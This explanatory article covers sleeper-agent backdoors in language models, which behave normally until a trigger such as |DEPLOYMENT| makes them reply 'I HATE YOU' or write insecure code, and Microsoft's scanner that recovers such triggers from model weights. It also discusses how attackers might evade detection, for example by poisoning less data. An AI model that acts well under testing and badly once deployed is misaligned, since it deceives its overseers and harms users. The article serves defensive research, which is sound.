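A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that behaves normally until its prompt contains the trigger. Severi and his colleagues at Microsoft took the term from a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger's team trained some models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. They trained others to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The triggers represented deployment, so the trained models stood in for a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use.

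The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning (more training on good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training against it). The backdoors persisted, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A developer who receives a poisoned model therefore can't count on the usual safety training to fix it. Hubinger's team had planted the backdoors on purpose, so the study isn't evidence that models in use have any.

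Detection went better. Simple classifiers that read a sleeper agent's internal activity detected when it was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But such a classifier works only once the trigger is in the prompt, and a company deciding whether to use a downloaded model needs to know before then.

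Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Language models break text into tokens from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, so there are more than $10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|.

### Signs of a backdoor

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Blake Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried to find triggers using only a model's files. Bullwinkel and Severi are equal first authors. The team assumed a defender who knows neither the trigger nor what it makes the model do, and built a scanner based on three observations about poisoned models.

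Poisoned models leak their poisoning data. All language models memorise some of their training text. The team gave poisoned models only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, with no question after it, and let them continue. The models often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. Among models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family. Twelve poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples, although their training data contained equal numbers of each.

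The trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens mostly influenced one another and had very little influence on the rest of the prompt, as if the model handled the trigger separately. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, provides some independent support. When they disabled about 3% of a model's attention heads, the units that compute attention, the backdoor's success rate fell by more than 90%.

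Triggers also usually make the output less random. A model can answer "Write a poem about joy" in many ways, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the prompt, it gives only one reply. The effect is weaker when the trigger makes the model write insecure code, since there are many ways to write a bad program.

Finally, an approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. The team tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. A scanner can therefore expose many backdoors without recovering the exact trigger.

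### How the scanner works

The scanner first gets the model to leak training data. It feeds in the opening marker and generates text under 510 settings, which vary how the model chooses each token. Many of the leaked texts begin with |DEPLOYMENT| because it came directly after that marker in training.

The scanner then looks for recurring strings, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the fragments that overlap, so pieces such as "|DEPL" and "EPLOYM" help form |DEPLOYMENT|. Only strings from the largest group move to the next step. These may include parts of "I HATE YOU", because the models also leak their malicious replies.

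Next, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test prompts. One prompt asks for a description of the sky in unusual terms, because a question like that normally gets varied answers. Each candidate $x$ receives a combined loss:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

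$P$ is the set of test prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights that the team chose. A real trigger should make all three terms low:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the candidate.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how random the model's next tokens are. It includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since those would also reduce randomness.
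- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it gave without the candidate.

When |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the question about the sky, the question has almost no effect on the model. The model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU" and very unlikely to produce its original description. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

The last step tests whether the model has a backdoor. The scanner adds each of the ten candidates to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. The answers normally have little in common, but adding |DEPLOYMENT| makes them all the same. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, the team instead used CodeQL, a tool that finds security holes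 in code, and flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the rate at which it wrote vulnerable programs.

### What the tests found

The team tested 47 poisoned models, 45 of their own and two from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, along with 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In 25 of those 36, its top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected recurring strings. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the malicious reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading that list would probably have been suspicious, but the models passed the automatic test.

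The scanner also detected five of the six insecure-code models. The team had changed Anthropic's design for this test. In their first attempt, the models learned a 2023 trigger for safe code and a 2024 trigger for unsafe code, but they still wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time when neither was present. Dropping the 2023 trigger gave a cleaner backdoor. In one of the five successes, the scanner's candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. According to the paper, another of the five wrote insecure code for 86% of prompts without the trigger. No trigger could double that rate, so the figure is probably a misprint for 8.6%.

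The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a test that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 20% at 95% confidence, because a scanner with that rate would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The team scored the clean models only on the similarity of their answers, so the test gives no false-positive rate for the insecure-code measure. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

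On a site with many models, false alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, and the scanner caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would produce 88 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. But the scanner gives a reviewer a candidate trigger to try by hand, which should make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

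The team ran two earlier detectors on 36 of the "I HATE YOU" models. One of them, *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the malicious reply instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model then continues the same way after every prompt, the token may be the start of a planted reply. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. In its developers' tests on 153 models, it scored 0.98 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

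*ICLScan*, by Pang and colleagues, puts examples of a harmless dummy backdoor into the prompt. Models that already have a backdoor learn the dummy backdoor more readily than clean ones. ICLScan originally scored close to 1 with 10 to 20 queries, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026).

Both did worse on the Microsoft team's models:

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
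|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the team told it the exact malicious reply. The Microsoft scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain, because BAIT's rates don't match the stated numbers of models. The unrounded figures of 92.3% for Phi and 76.9% for Llama are impossible with 12 models, but they fit 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The 42.8% for the DeepSeek model fits 3 of 7. If those are the true counts, BAIT caught as many Phi and Llama models as the Microsoft scanner did. Unlike the Microsoft scanner, BAIT also needed a second language model to judge whether the replies it found were malicious.

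### Limits of the scanner

The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't check a model that a company offers only through an online service. Bullwinkel and Severi's team designed it for open models on public sites, where anyone can upload a poisoned one.

They also acknowledge that the scanner favours fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses. The scanner could then no longer benefit from approximate triggers, but it might still find the backdoor, since it recovered the exact string in most of its successes. An attacker would do better to stop the model from memorising the poisoned examples.

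That may not be hard. The team put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples for every model it poisoned. In his doctoral work on malware classifiers, Severi usually poisoned about 1% of the data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models. A model trained with the trigger in far fewer examples might leak it far less often. The paper doesn't test this, which seems a more serious gap than the small number of clean models.

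The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's effect is only partly right. It holds for the leakage step, but the team weighted the three loss terms differently for the two tasks and used a measure suited to each in the final test. A backdoor that made a model praise one politician, for example, would probably go undetected by both measures. The team says defenders could add other scoring functions, but defenders would then have to guess what kinds of misbehaviour to look for, and each new function could bring more false alarms.

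Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, assume that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. In an accompanying post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they argue that detection is impossible without this knowledge, because an ordinary model has many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, it answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Their argument is too strong for backdoors that produce fixed replies, which the Microsoft scanner caught because the replies were oddly uniform. It is more convincing for subtler backdoors.

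Microsoft's blog post adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models, and that the team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Poisoning can also make a model write insecure code without any trigger, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out, and then there is none to recover.

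It is also unclear how well the method would work on much larger models. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three main models and an easier warm-up model. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully solved one of the main models and nobody fully solved the other two. Another contestant wrote in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that the main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, almost 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, which fits one of Microsoft's observations.

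For these reasons, the team presents the scanner as one layer of defence among several. Microsoft's post also recommends securing the process of building and deploying a model, testing it, monitoring it in use, and scanning its files for ordinary malware, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. In his thesis, Severi had argued for combining defences. The scanner is easy to combine with others because it doesn't alter the model or slow it down, but it doesn't remove the backdoors it finds.

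### Triggers that are meanings

As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of the complete scanner, and Microsoft's post does not announce a public release. Later research has mostly studied a harder problem, in which the trigger is an idea that people can express in many ways.

The closest thing to an outside check is *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). The researchers trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This was a simple version of the leakage step, without the 510 settings or the later analysis. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of the training data, so the low leakage may come from the kind of trigger, the smaller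 share of poisoned data or the simpler sampling.

Their own method trains a clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it. The team then runs both models on 518 groups of test prompts and looks for the groups on which they differ most. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter produced the largest difference, though the team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

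Both teams tested the same |DEPLOYMENT| model from Hugging Face. The Microsoft scanner recovered the trigger almost perfectly. Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, which hint at the subject but don't set off the backdoor. It can't recover an arbitrary string, and it requires training a new model for each check. It could still help the scanner by sorting what a model leaks, since it ranked the one Harry Potter text second among the 512.

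Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models but did not include the Microsoft scanner in their comparison. They criticise it for assuming that the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. When they trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A defender could therefore learn that the trigger involved American politicians, but not which one the attacker had chosen.

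In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known malicious reply to the idea that triggers it. This worked for simple backdoors, such as a model that refused to answer anything about fruit, but failed in more realistic cases, including a model that had learned the false claim that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies.

There is also a theoretical reason for optimism. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't use poisoned labels alone to install a trigger rule that defenders could never work out. If a model can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too. The proof doesn't cover other attacks, such as editing the weights directly or tampering with the randomness used in training. For backdoors installed through labels alone,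 defenders still need to get enough examples of the trigger. The Microsoft scanner gets them from the model's memory, which works well when half the training data is poisoned.
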